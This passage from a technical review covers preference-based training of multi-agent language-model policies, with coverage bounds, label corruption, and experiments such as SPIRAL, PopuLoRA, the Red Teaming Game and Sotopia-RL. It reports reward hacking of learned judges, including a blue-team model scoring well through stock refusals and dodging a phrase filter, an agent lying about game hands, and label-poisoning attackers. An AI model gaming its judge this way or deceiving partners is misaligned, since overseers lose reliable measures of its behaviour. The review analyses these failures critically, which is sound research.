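Taking the worst-covered opponent can be too pessimistic, because some opponents that are missing from the data could do little damage. A refined version of the bound lets the analysis substitute a better-covered opponent at a price. Write $\underline J(\pi^*,\mu)$ for the lowest plausible score of the equilibrium policy against an opponent $\mu$, and let $\tilde\mu$ be the opponent for which this score is lowest. The shortfall is then at most

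$$\min_{\mu}\left\{ 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{C(\mu)}{n}} + \underline J(\pi^*,\mu) - \underline J(\pi^*,\tilde\mu) \right\}.$$

Suppose the equilibrium policy's lowest plausible win rate is 40 per cent against $\tilde\mu$, which the data cover poorly, and 45 per cent against an opponent they cover well. Suppose also that the coverage terms for the two opponents are 0.30 and 0.05. Using $\tilde\mu$ gives a limit of 0.30. Using the well-covered opponent gives a limit of 0.10, which is its coverage term of 0.05 plus the 0.05 difference in win rates.

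The refined bound does little for a strategy such as F. Without any labels for F, the honest equilibrium's lowest plausible result against it would be close to total defeat. Replacing F with a familiar opponent would then add a large difference in scores, leaving the bound about as weak as before. The refinement helps with unfamiliar opponents that the judge can already identify as not very dangerous.

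Both versions assume that one of the preference functions available to the judge is exactly right. Under the misspecification that Ackermann and colleagues describe, none of them is, and even good coverage yields only the best compromise among them.

### Wrong labels

The results so far assume that labels follow the true reward apart from random noise. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, studied how much coverage matters when some of the data is corrupted. In their model, an attacker sees the whole dataset and can change the transcripts and labels in up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of it however they like. Each comparison has a separate label for every player, since the same negotiation can go well for the buyer and badly for the seller.

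The total that players could gain by deviating grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ with uniform coverage, but with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ with unilateral coverage. Cutting the corrupted share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce that part of the error to roughly a quarter in the uniform case but only to half in the unilateral case. Unilateral coverage is enough to learn from, but the limit on the damage from wrong labels is looser. Nika and colleagues leave open whether a better method could close this gap.

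Uniform coverage determines every weight in the reward, so a robust version of the usual fitting procedure, which limits the influence of suspicious data, recovers weights close to the true ones. With unilateral coverage, the data barely constrain some weights, and many different reward functions fit the labels about equally well. The method has to search among these functions for the one that makes the equilibrium look worst, then choose a policy that performs well under that function.

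These bounds are more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size. The bound for uniform coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the game and exceeds 22,000 at ten steps. Both methods also have to examine every joint policy, which is impossible in games of realistic size. Nika and colleagues offer a faster method for a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal may coordinate the players, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The error from corrupted labels again grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

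Labels can also become misleading without an attacker. When sellers learn to bluff about their costs, this happens to labels from when they were honest. If those labels make up a small share of the data, the same analysis can treat them as corrupted, since it allows any kind of error. But the theory offers no protection if most of the labelled transcripts rest on sellers' claims, because $\epsilon$ must be below one half.

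### Experiments in small games

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory in small multi-agent games. They fitted reward models to simulated preferences generated from the games' true rewards, then trained policies on the fitted models. One game was Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen and must coordinate to prepare and deliver dishes. The datasets combined different kinds of play, and the policies' returns in Overcooked varied greatly from one dataset to another.

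| Labelled play | Return in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| Diversified, with players at several levels of skill | 238.9 |
| With unilateral data, in which one player departs from expert play | 221.8 |
| Expert and random | 35.3 |
| Expert only | 3.4 |

The theory predicts the poor result for expert data. Two expert games look much alike, so the differences $z_n$ are small and the labels carry little information about what makes the play good. Adding random games provides a strong contrast, but the reward model mostly learns to tell competent play from aimless play. Unilateral data show the effect of one cook's mistakes while the other keeps playing well, and they raised the return to more than six times the level reached with expert and random play. Diversified data added another 8 per cent.

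Overcooked is a cooperative game, so these results apply more directly to partners than to opponents. The simulated labels also followed the Bradley–Terry model used to train the reward models. Human labellers would be less consistent, and their judgement of a clumsy but successful game might not match its Overcooked reward.

Varied data helped less in Tag, a game in which some agents chase others. The quality of the expert play mattered more there. This result is evidence against the idea that more varied data are always better. The theory doesn't imply that either, because it requires coverage around good play. With a fixed number of labels, adding weak players can improve coverage of mistakes but leave fewer examples of the skills the policy needs.

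Zhang and colleagues also varied a penalty that keeps the policy near the data by lowering the reward for play that is rare in the labelled set. The penalty has roughly the same role as the error bars in the theory. Without it, the diversified dataset, which had given the best result, led to a return of 0 in Overcooked.

This is strong evidence that coverage alone does not make a reward model safe to optimise. Even a diversified dataset contains a tiny share of all possible games, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates outside that share. The size of the drop may be partly specific to Overcooked, which gives points only for delivered dishes, so a pair of cooks who do almost everything right but never deliver a dish would still score zero.

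The comparison also doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution. The same dataset determines how accurate the model is and which kinds of play are not penalized, so diversified data could have helped in both ways. In a negotiation, such a penalty would have to account for both sides' messages, which a KL penalty on the buyer alone does not.

The reward models with lower errors in predicting rewards did not consistently lead to policies with higher returns. A developer therefore can't choose among datasets just by fitting a reward model to each and comparing the errors.

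A later method for cooperative games, *O-MAPL* (2025), learns directly from preferences without fitting a separate reward model. It does this by using the mathematical link between rewards and each action's expected future return. The stated reason is that training in two stages is unstable. *O-MAPL* outperformed existing methods on two standard sets of multi-agent tasks, with preferences generated by rules or by language models. Removing the separate stage may make training more stable, but the comparisons still contain no information about play that nobody labelled.

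### Dividing a label budget

Covering every pairing takes many labels because the number of pairings grows with the square of the population size. Twelve members make 78 pairings if each also plays itself, so 10,000 labels divided equally give each pairing 128. If labellers compare a pairing's transcripts with a fixed set of reference transcripts, 128 comparisons estimate how often they prefer that pairing's play with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points.

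If one member is the equilibrium policy, unilateral coverage of the current population requires only the 12 pairings that include it. Each pairing then gets 833 labels, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points. If the equilibrium mixes more members, more pairings are needed and each gets fewer labels.

| Members in the equilibrium mixture | Pairings with at least one of them | Labels per pairing |
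|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 833 |
| 3 | 33 | 303 |
| 6 | 57 | 175 |
| 12 | 78 | 128 |

Dividing the labels equally among pairings becomes impractical in larger populations. A hundred members make 5,050 pairings, which would get about two labels each, whereas the pairings that include one anchor would still get 100 each. AlphaStar's league of almost 900 players would make about 400,000 pairings, or one label for every 40 of them.

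Developers don't know the equilibrium when they buy the labels, so they may choose a poor anchor and label departures from the wrong policy. Those labels may still be useful. In the example with F, labels anchored on rock would have shown that rock beats F, and that one correction was enough to keep PSRO at the honest mixture. Labels around an anchor also cover only departures to existing members, while unilateral coverage includes every policy that training might produce later. Developers can respond by choosing what to label as training goes on.

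These figures treat every pairing as if the judge had to learn it from scratch. A reward model with shared features needs much less, because a label for one pairing also improves its estimates for others. If the reward depends on $d$ features and there are $N$ labelled pairs, the squared uncertainty averaged over those pairs is at most $d/N$. For 10,000 labels, this gives

| Features | Limit on typical uncertainty |
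|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 |
| 78 (one for each pairing) | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

With 20 features, the calculation no longer depends on the size of the population. But the limit applies only to pairs like the labelled ones. In the haggling example, the uncertainty was 10 even with only two features and 10,000 labels, because the ask had never varied.

The features must also represent how co-players interact. Suppose there are 12 buyers and 12 sellers, and a reward model computes the buyer's result as the sum of the buyer's skill and the seller's generosity. Labels for the 23 pairings that include a chosen buyer or a chosen seller would then determine all 144 results. But in rock-paper-scissors, rock does better than paper against scissors and worse against the other two throws, and no sum of separate ratings can produce that pattern. An additive model therefore needs few labels but cannot represent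 the cycles that researchers built population methods to handle.

### Co-players from other model families

A developer who wants varied co-players may bring in models from other companies or with different training histories, whose text may be far from the labelled data. Ye and colleagues used Google's Gemma-7B-it to generate answers to 15,000 prompts as data for training the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4, even though they belong to the same family. They also cite earlier work in which training made a model's answers, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings.

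These figures probably overstate the problem for the judge. KL divergence adds up every difference in wording over a long answer, including differences no labeller would care about. The coverage coefficient depends only on differences that affect the judge's errors. Probability ratios give an upper bound on this coefficient, but it can be far smaller if the judge relies on features that both models' answers share. How well a reward model transfers between families therefore has to be measured on the transcripts themselves.

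The design of the judge affects how well it generalises from the same labels. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model, which reads both answers together, on the same comparisons and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. The training data contained little mathematics or coding. On reasoning tasks, the preference model was right 94.8 per cent of the time and the reward model 87.8 per cent when both started from Llama 3 8B, compared with 80.7 and 74.2 per cent when both started from Gemma-2B-it. On ordinary chat, the two were within about a point of each other.

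This shows better generalisation to an unfamiliar subject, not to an unfamiliar writer. In the chat results, the two judges built on Gemma-2B-it were right in at least 95 per cent of ordinary comparisons but in only about 41 per cent of a harder set, which is worse than guessing. A judge can therefore look reliable when answers differ clearly and still fail when the differences are subtle, as they are likely to be between strong members of a population. Leaving one model family out of the labelled data and testing the judge on that family's transcripts would directly measure transfer to an unfamiliar writer, ideally with test pairs close in quality.

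## Population methods tried on language models

Researchers have mostly tried population methods on language models in settings where a game's rules or a checking program can supply the reward. These experiments show whether a wider choice of opponents helps when the payoffs are correct. The Red Teaming Game, an earlier project from 2023, used policy-space response oracles with a learned judge, so its results also depend on the judge's errors.

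### Self-play without stored opponents

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. The game engine gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Both sides always used the latest version of the model, so this was naive self-play with no population.

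Training one network towards opposite goals can be unstable, partly because one role may be easier than the other. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward the model receives. If the first player wins 70 per cent of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.4, so a win counts for 0.6 when the model moves first and 1.4 when it moves second. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

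With the correction, playing games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7. Most of the gain didn't depend on playing a variety of games, since self-play on poker alone raised the average to 43.4. A model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved much less, from 60.4 to 61.8.

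Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against random moves failed. Training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite helped at first and then levelled off, and self-play ended with better results on both games and reasoning. They also compared win rates during training:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against itself 16 steps earlier |
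|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The paper interprets the model's rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that it was exploiting a static opponent, but the win rate would also rise if the model were getting better at the games. The self-play results are also ambiguous, because a model that cycles through strategies can keep beating its recent versions. The benchmark results are better evidence that the model learned more from a changing opponent than from a fixed one.

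These results don't show what a population would add, because no model trained against its older checkpoints. In AlphaStar's experiments, an agent trained by self-play alone was nearly as strong as one trained with the best mix, but it was much worse at beating its own past versions. A comparison with a checkpoint only 16 steps old would probably miss that kind of forgetting.

SPIRAL varied the games instead of the opponents. Averaged across six different games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model trained on three games won 59.5 per cent, and the best model trained on a single game won 52.9 per cent. In the negotiation game, however, the three-game model won 33.2 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for the model trained only on negotiation. The ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had none of this training, won 46.2 per cent.

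### Past selves in social dilemmas

A population matters differently when players could gain by cooperating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied social dilemmas, in which selfish play benefits a player in the short term but leaves all players worse off if everyone plays selfishly. A formula computes the reward in each game.

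In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players share ten coins. A rock-paper-scissors draw decides which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1, and each player knows only its own hand. They exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. When both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the low-value player asks for nothing instead, the payoffs are 100 and 0, an average of 50. Which player has the high value changes over the rounds, so both do better in the long run if they take turns letting the other have all the coins.

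Ordinary reinforcement learning led every model family that Piche and colleagues tested to greedy play. They therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning signal. Let $A^i_t$ be player $i$'s advantage in round $t$, meaning how much better its result was than expected. Player 1 learns from

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term and $\gamma$ gives less weight to distant rounds. If player 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help player 2. After a bad run the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt player 2. The resulting policy tends to return cooperation and punish greed.

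In each game, the learner also played against a stored older copy of itself with a fixed probability, and against its current version otherwise. The main agents in AlphaStar's league trained on a similar mix of self-play and stored opponents, but this setup had no exploiters. Each stored copy was an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared base model whose weights stay frozen.

Piche and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, with three training runs of each version. The table shows the average reward per round.

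| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without stored copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Stored copies, without Advantage Alignment | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play by both sides | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The first two rows differ only in the use of stored opponents. The learner needed these opponents to escape greedy play in the version of the splitting game without messages. Removing them made little difference in the other two games.

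The third row shows that stored copies alone were not enough. When an opponent asks for every coin, a player's best immediate reply is to do the same, even if the player values the coins little. Mutual greed is therefore an equilibrium of a single round, and adding greedy opponents to training gives the learner no incentive to ask for less. Advantage Alignment changed the learner's objective, and the stored copies then sometimes helped the learner achieve it.

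Results varied between runs. In the splitting game without messages, the full method's reward had a standard deviation of 17 points, more than half its gain over greedy play. In the main experiments, two of eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another seven-billion-parameter model, Olmo3, all three runs broke down.

They also tested the finished agent as a league would, by freezing it and training an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split. The exploiter learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, took an increasing share of the reward, sometimes by lying about whose hand won. Training an exploiter tests robustness better than play against past selves, although a stronger exploiter might still find a weakness.

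Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, also mix current and frozen past opponents, and a verifier determines their payoffs.

### Populations that set their own problems

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained four "teachers" to write short programming problems and four "students" to solve them. A Python program checked the problems and the answers. All eight were adapters on one frozen seven-billion-parameter model.

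A teacher earns more for problems that its student finds difficult but not impossible. If a share $\rho$ of the student's eight attempts succeed, the teacher's reward for a valid problem is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\rho & \text{if } \rho > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } \rho = 0. \end{cases}$$

The best problem is therefore one that the student solves once in eight attempts, which earns 0.875. An invalid problem earns −1.

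This reward depends on the co-player (the student) as well as the verifier. As the student improves, the correct reward for the same problem falls, and the verifier measures the change by running the student's new answers. A reward model trained to predict difficulty from earlier students' answers would go out of date.

The system gives each member a skill rating and favours pairings that should produce close matches. This resembles the version of prioritised fictitious self-play that favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Every ten training steps, the system replaces the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student. Each replacement is either an altered copy of a highly rated member or a combination of two such members. In separate tests, these new adapters needed 10 to 20 steps of training to recover their parents' performance, so some may be replaced before they catch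 up.

All the members keep learning, and none of their opponents are frozen past copies. Opponents vary at any one time, but a student may stop meeting the kinds of problem it once found hard. A single rating per member also cannot represent a cycle, in which each member beats the next and the last beats the first, so the system may discard a member that would have beaten a later opponent.

The baseline, a single adapter that wrote problems and solved them itself, learned to write problems it could almost always solve. By step 100, one of its problems was a function that multiplied a number by three. The population's problems grew more complex over training, and its students' success rates rose and fell as teachers adapted. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also place *Language Self-Play* (2025) among the methods that use one model on both sides. They argue that these methods are flawed because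 the network that creates the problems also determines, directly or indirectly, how difficult they seem.

The most useful comparison is with a single teacher and a single student. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on ten coding and mathematics benchmarks, with LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, shown separately. The figures for the two multi-adapter versions are their students' scores.

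| Training | Adapters | LiveCodeBench | Average of the other nine | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 1 | 16.5 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 2 | 17.3 | 48.5 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers and four students | 8 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 45.5 |

Separating the teacher from the student accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues agree that this separation is the main cause. Going from two adapters to eight raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10 points but lowered the average score on the other nine benchmarks by 1 point. The population may therefore help with some unfamiliar programming tasks, but the results don't show a general benefit.

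Even the overall gain is uncertain, because the baseline's average has a reported standard deviation of 3.2 points, about the size of the gain. The text of *PopuLoRA* reports higher scores on every benchmark measured, but in its detailed results the population scored slightly below the baseline on AIME 2024 and GSM8K. A population of eight teachers and eight students averaged about 42.5, but it had only half as much training, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of population size.

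Increasing the number of adapters from two to eight also changes several things at once. The larger population has more partners, can choose among pairings and replaces weak members with combinations of strong ones. The scores don't show which of these changes improved performance on LiveCodeBench.

### Response oracles with a learned judge

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the full method of policy-space response oracles. In its setting, called the Red Teaming Game, a red team tries to obtain unsafe replies over three rounds of conversation, and a blue team tries to reply safely. Each team has its own population of language models with three billion parameters.

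The judge was a reward model of the same size, fitted to human safety comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. It scored each exchange above zero if the reply was unsafe and below zero if it was safe. The blue team's reward was the negative of the red team's, which made the game zero-sum.

Each population starts with one model and grows through the usual PSRO loop, in which each team trains a new model against the other team's current equilibrium mixture. Each new red model starts from the same initial checkpoint, much as AlphaStar's exploiters did after a reset.

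In Ma and colleagues' experiments, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. For comparison, average scores in their evaluations ranged from about −15 to 10. They take the fall as evidence that the populations approached a Nash equilibrium. However, the exploitability calculation uses the judge's scores and appears to consider only switches to models already in the populations, so it leaves out the judge's errors and any stronger model that training failed to find.

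Suppose neither player can gain more than $\gamma = 0.8$ in the judge's scores by changing its policy, and those scores are wrong by at most $e = 2$ points at the equilibrium and at every departure from it. Under the $2e+\gamma$ bound, a player's true gain could then be as much as 4.8. It could also be much lower, but running more iterations with the same judge would not show how large it is.

The convergence proof has the same limitation. It applies to fictitious play in which the best responses become increasingly accurate and the weight on a bonus for varied output shrinks to zero. Under those conditions, the policies approach an equilibrium of the game as the judge scores it.

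Training against opponents that kept changing seemed to make the models less specialised, at least by the judge's scores. A positive score in the following table favours the red team.

| Red team | Blue team | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against one fixed opponent | Its fixed training opponent | 10.02 |
| Trained against one fixed opponent | Trained in the populations | −6.90 |
| Its fixed training opponent | Trained against one fixed opponent | −9.65 |
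| Trained in the populations | Trained against one fixed opponent | 7.43 |

In both cases, a model that beat its training opponent lost clearly to a model from the populations. Like SPIRAL, this experiment compares changing opponents with a fixed one. It doesn't include a run in which each side trained only against the other's latest model, so it cannot show how much the older models contributed.

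The populations also produced more varied output, but Ma and colleagues explicitly rewarded the red team for variety, so the changing opponents may not explain all of the increase.

### Moving opponents and Goodhart's law

Ma and colleagues argue more broadly that training against a fixed opponent makes success a static target, whereas a changing opponent weakens Goodhart's law and reduces reward hacking. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people or systems optimise for it.

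Ma and colleagues fitted the judge before training and describe no refit during the game. Although the opponents changed, both populations optimised for the same judge throughout, so the measure subject to Goodhart's law was as static as it would have been with one opponent.

Training against changing opponents can reduce the reward for a habit that works on only one opponent, but it does not remove an error in the judge that raises a model's score against every opponent.

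Ma and colleagues report in their appendix that the blue team consistently received better scores for starting its answers with a stock phrase about being an AI model and then refusing to engage. They thought the judge was encouraging this pattern and tried to filter it out with a list of phrases, but the blue team found many other ways to refuse that the list didn't cover. It had moved from exploiting the judge to exploiting a hand-written correction to the judge, even though its opponents were changing.

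They also ran the same population algorithm with two judges, one fitted to 30,000 labelled examples and the other to 300,000. The first judge overfitted and gave scores on a much larger scale. The population did not compensate for this weaker judge: training was less stable, and the models' output became much more repetitive. The evidence comes from training curves and inspected conversations, not a numerical measure of repetition.

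In another check, Ma and colleagues had several models write political news headlines. Their judge scored the examples between 7 and 15, in the harmful range, while a widely used online detector flagged none of them. The two systems may define harm differently, but on these examples the judge seems to have treated political subject matter itself as a sign of harm.

According to the appendix, a judge that gets no new labels becomes less accurate as the policies change, and red teaming makes this worse because it rewards exploration. The results support the claim that training against changing opponents reduces overfitting to an opponent, which is narrower than the claim in the introduction. They provide no good evidence that it reduces exploitation of a fixed judge.

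### What the populations cost

The four methods differ in how many models they must store and how many matches they must play.

| Method | Stored models | Matches or samples | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against itself | One | 128 samples per step for 400 steps | About 51,000 samples on eight graphics processors |
| Current model with past selves | One current adapter and several older ones | Stored copies replace the current opponent in some games | No payoff table |
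| Four teachers and four students | Eight adapters | Four pairings per step for 200 steps | 80 hours, compared with 61 for one adapter |
| Response oracles on both sides | 16 models per side after 15 iterations | About 20,000 conversations for each new model | About 600,000 training conversations, plus a table of 256 pairings |

A large population of adapters takes little disk space. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that each adapter takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the shared base model. At 40 megabytes each, a population the size of AlphaStar's, with 900 adapters, would need 36 gigabytes.

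Training a population of adapters takes more resources than storing it. In *PopuLoRA*, training eight adapters took only 1.31 times as long as training one because the graphics processors could handle requests for all of them together, but it required eight times as many model updates. The comparison is fair per adapter because each received as many updates as the single one, but it doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should train eight adapters or train one for longer.

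Skill ratings also reduce the number of matches. Four teachers and four students have 16 possible pairings, but *PopuLoRA* plays only four at each step. The reduction grows with the population, though ratings lose the information about cycles that a full payoff table would contain.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* represents policies as programs, which take up almost no storage and run without a language model. This works well when the game accepts simple moves, but such programs would handle open-ended negotiation poorly.

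The number of labels also matters with a learned judge. In the Red Teaming Game, the judge scores about 1.8 million exchanges from 600,000 three-round conversations. It was trained on roughly 300,000 labelled examples, all collected before either population began to change.

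## Varied partners in dialogue training

The models in the Red Teaming Game played only against opponents from their own experiment. A deployed dialogue agent talks to people and models that took no part in its training, and its score may fall with these new partners. This may be because the agent adapted to its old partner's habits, or because the new partner makes the goal harder for any agent to reach. The judge may also score conversations with the new partner differently, even if the agent does equally well.

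A comparison with the same agent before reinforcement learning helps to separate these causes. Let $S_j(\pi,m)$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives policy $\pi$ with partner $m$, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training. The trained policy's lead with that partner is

$$L_j(m) = S_j(\pi,m) - S_j(\pi_0,m).$$

If a new partner is simply harder, both scores fall and the lead stays about the same. If the lead shrinks, some of the gain from training probably held only with the old partner. A judge's general bias against a partner cancels out of the lead, but any bias towards the trained policy's way of talking remains in it.

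### Sotopia-RL with five partners

Sotopia is a role-playing environment in which two agents with private goals bargain, persuade or cooperate in everyday situations. A language model, usually GPT-4o, rates from 0 to 10 how far each agent reached its goal. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for this environment. They first trained it to imitate conversations GPT-4o had held with itself. GPT-4o then rated how much each message in such conversations had contributed to the goal, the relationship and the exchange of knowledge. They trained a reward model to predict the average of the three ratings from the conversation so far, and used its predictions as the reward for training the agent.

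The table gives goal scores on the 14 hardest scenarios, all judged by GPT-4o. The "imitation model" is the agent before reinforcement learning, and the last column gives the lead of the agent trained on all three ratings.

| Partner | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on goal ratings only | Trained on all three ratings | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
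| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

When Claude replaced the imitation model as the partner, the fully trained agent lost 1.04 points and the untrained one lost 0.22. Claude's difficulty as a partner therefore explains about a fifth of the trained agent's drop, and the rest is lost gains from reinforcement learning. With DeepSeek-V3, the trained agent lost 1.37 points and the untrained one 0.76, so the partner's difficulty explains more than half of the drop. The trained agent's lead over the untrained one grew with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was not an entirely new partner, since it had written the conversations that the agent imitated.

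The remaining lead of 0.17 with Claude is too small to count as an improvement. Yu and colleagues report 7.17 for the trained agent with GPT-4o in their main results and 7.39 in their partner comparison, so two measurements of the same pairing differ by 0.22.

The agent trained only on goal ratings did worse than the untrained agent when paired with two of the five partners. A developer who tested it only with the imitation model would have seen a gain of 0.45 points and missed a loss of 0.43 with DeepSeek-V3.

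### What agreement among partners and judges excludes

Yu and colleagues also changed the judge. With the imitation model as partner, five language models all scored the trained agent above the untrained one, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. Yu and colleagues conclude from the consistent gains across partners and judges that there was "no reward hacking". They define reward hacking as improvement confined to one partner, tied to one evaluator or absent with people.

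The tests make it unlikely that the agent's gains came entirely from a trick that works on one partner, or that they depended on a quirk of GPT-4o that the other four judges lack. But the tests varied the partner only with GPT-4o as judge, and the judge only with the imitation model as partner. They cover nine of the 25 combinations of five partners and five judges. No test measured whether the gains with Claude or DeepSeek-V3 as partner hold under another judge.

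More fundamentally, changing the partner cannot reveal the error $a_i$ from the earlier model of judged payoffs, because this error raises a policy's score with every partner. Changing the judge can reveal it only if the new judge doesn't share the error, and errors often transfer from one judge to another.

Human ratings are better evidence, and Yu and colleagues collected them for three agents. One was Sotopia-π, an earlier agent trained by imitating good conversations, including its own.

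| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Trained on goal ratings only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Trained on all three ratings | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

From the first agent to the second, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39. From the second to the third, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09. People using a narrower range of scores than GPT-4o doesn't readily explain this gap, because that should have made the first human increase smaller too. GPT-4o's second increase may therefore be mostly judge error, although three averages without error bars are too little evidence to be sure. The rising correlation is consistent with this, because adding the same amount to every conversation's score doesn't change a correlation.

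Training on all three ratings together also made agents worse at keeping their own secrets, a side effect that agreement among five judges on goal scores would not reveal. The reward ignored secret-keeping, which Sotopia rates at zero or below. On the full set of 90 scenarios, that rating fell from −0.09 before reinforcement learning to −0.61 with all three ratings in the reward. Agents trained on any one of the three alone scored −0.06 or better.

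### Are stronger partners harder?

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the reward is divided among messages. The method simulates how a conversation would continue from different subsets of an agent's messages, and a judge scores the results. Each message's reward is its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds to the expected score, averaged over every order in which the messages could be added. If a message adds 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 in the six possible orders of three messages, its reward is 0.9.

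The method runs two simulated continuations for each subset, and these need a partner. A message's reward therefore partly reflects how that partner tends to respond. An opening concession earns a high reward if the simulated partner usually concedes something in return, and the reward model will keep rewarding it when the agent meets partners who don't.

The resulting agent scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as its partner and 6.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were 10.7 and 17.8 per cent lower than with Claude, or about 5.9 and 5.5. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to the partners' greater social intelligence and suggest training with more varied partners.

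The paper gives no baseline for the two Gemini partners, but its main results contain one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When that model took the agent's role, it scored 6.70 with GPT-4o as partner and 5.67 with itself, a fall of 15 per cent. The trained agent's score fell by about 17 per cent between the same two partners, so most of that drop probably comes from Gemini as a partner and not from the agent's training. Gemini was not clearly the stronger player here either, since GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. There is no similar check for Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-4o judged all of these conversations.

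Stronger partners can also make the task easier. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of thirteen policies against four opponents on a set of synthetic scenarios. All thirteen reached their goals more often against GPT-5.5, the strongest opponent, than against the small model Qwen2.5-7B. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded in 33.5 per cent of conversations with a copy of itself and in 52.5 per cent of those with GPT-5.5.

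One possible reason is that the judge's instructions require a quotation in which the other party confirms the goal, and treat a polite "That sounds nice" as a failure. A partner that closes with a plain "yes" therefore produces more recorded successes than a vague one, even if both would keep the agreement. Because the partner writes half of the judge's evidence, the effects of the partner and the judge are hard to separate.

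On the 14 hard Sotopia scenarios, most policies did worse against GPT-5.5 than against Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows goal scores for three versions of the same base model. Wang and colleagues retrained Sotopia-RL on their own data. Their new method, SocialRL, learns from whole conversations instead of single messages, and a language model scores each message on six qualities.

| Opponent | Untrained | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL |
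|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 6.92 | 6.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 4.68 | 6.06 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.58 | 4.43 | 6.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 5.54 |

Sotopia-RL's lead over the untrained model fell from 1.54 points against Qwen2.5-7B to almost nothing against the two strongest opponents. When the opponent changed from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.5, Sotopia-RL's score dropped by 2.58 points and the untrained model's by 1.20. A little under half of Sotopia-RL's drop therefore reflects an opponent that was harder for both models, and the rest was specific to the trained policy.

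SocialRL kept a lead of at least 0.96 against all four opponents. The description of its training names these same four models, so none of them is clearly unfamiliar to the agent. The paper's ablations change the algorithm and the rewards but not the range of opponents, so they don't show whether training against varied opponents produced the lead. The advantage also depends on the base model. Against GPT-5.5, SocialRL lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B's from 7.05 to 6.22.

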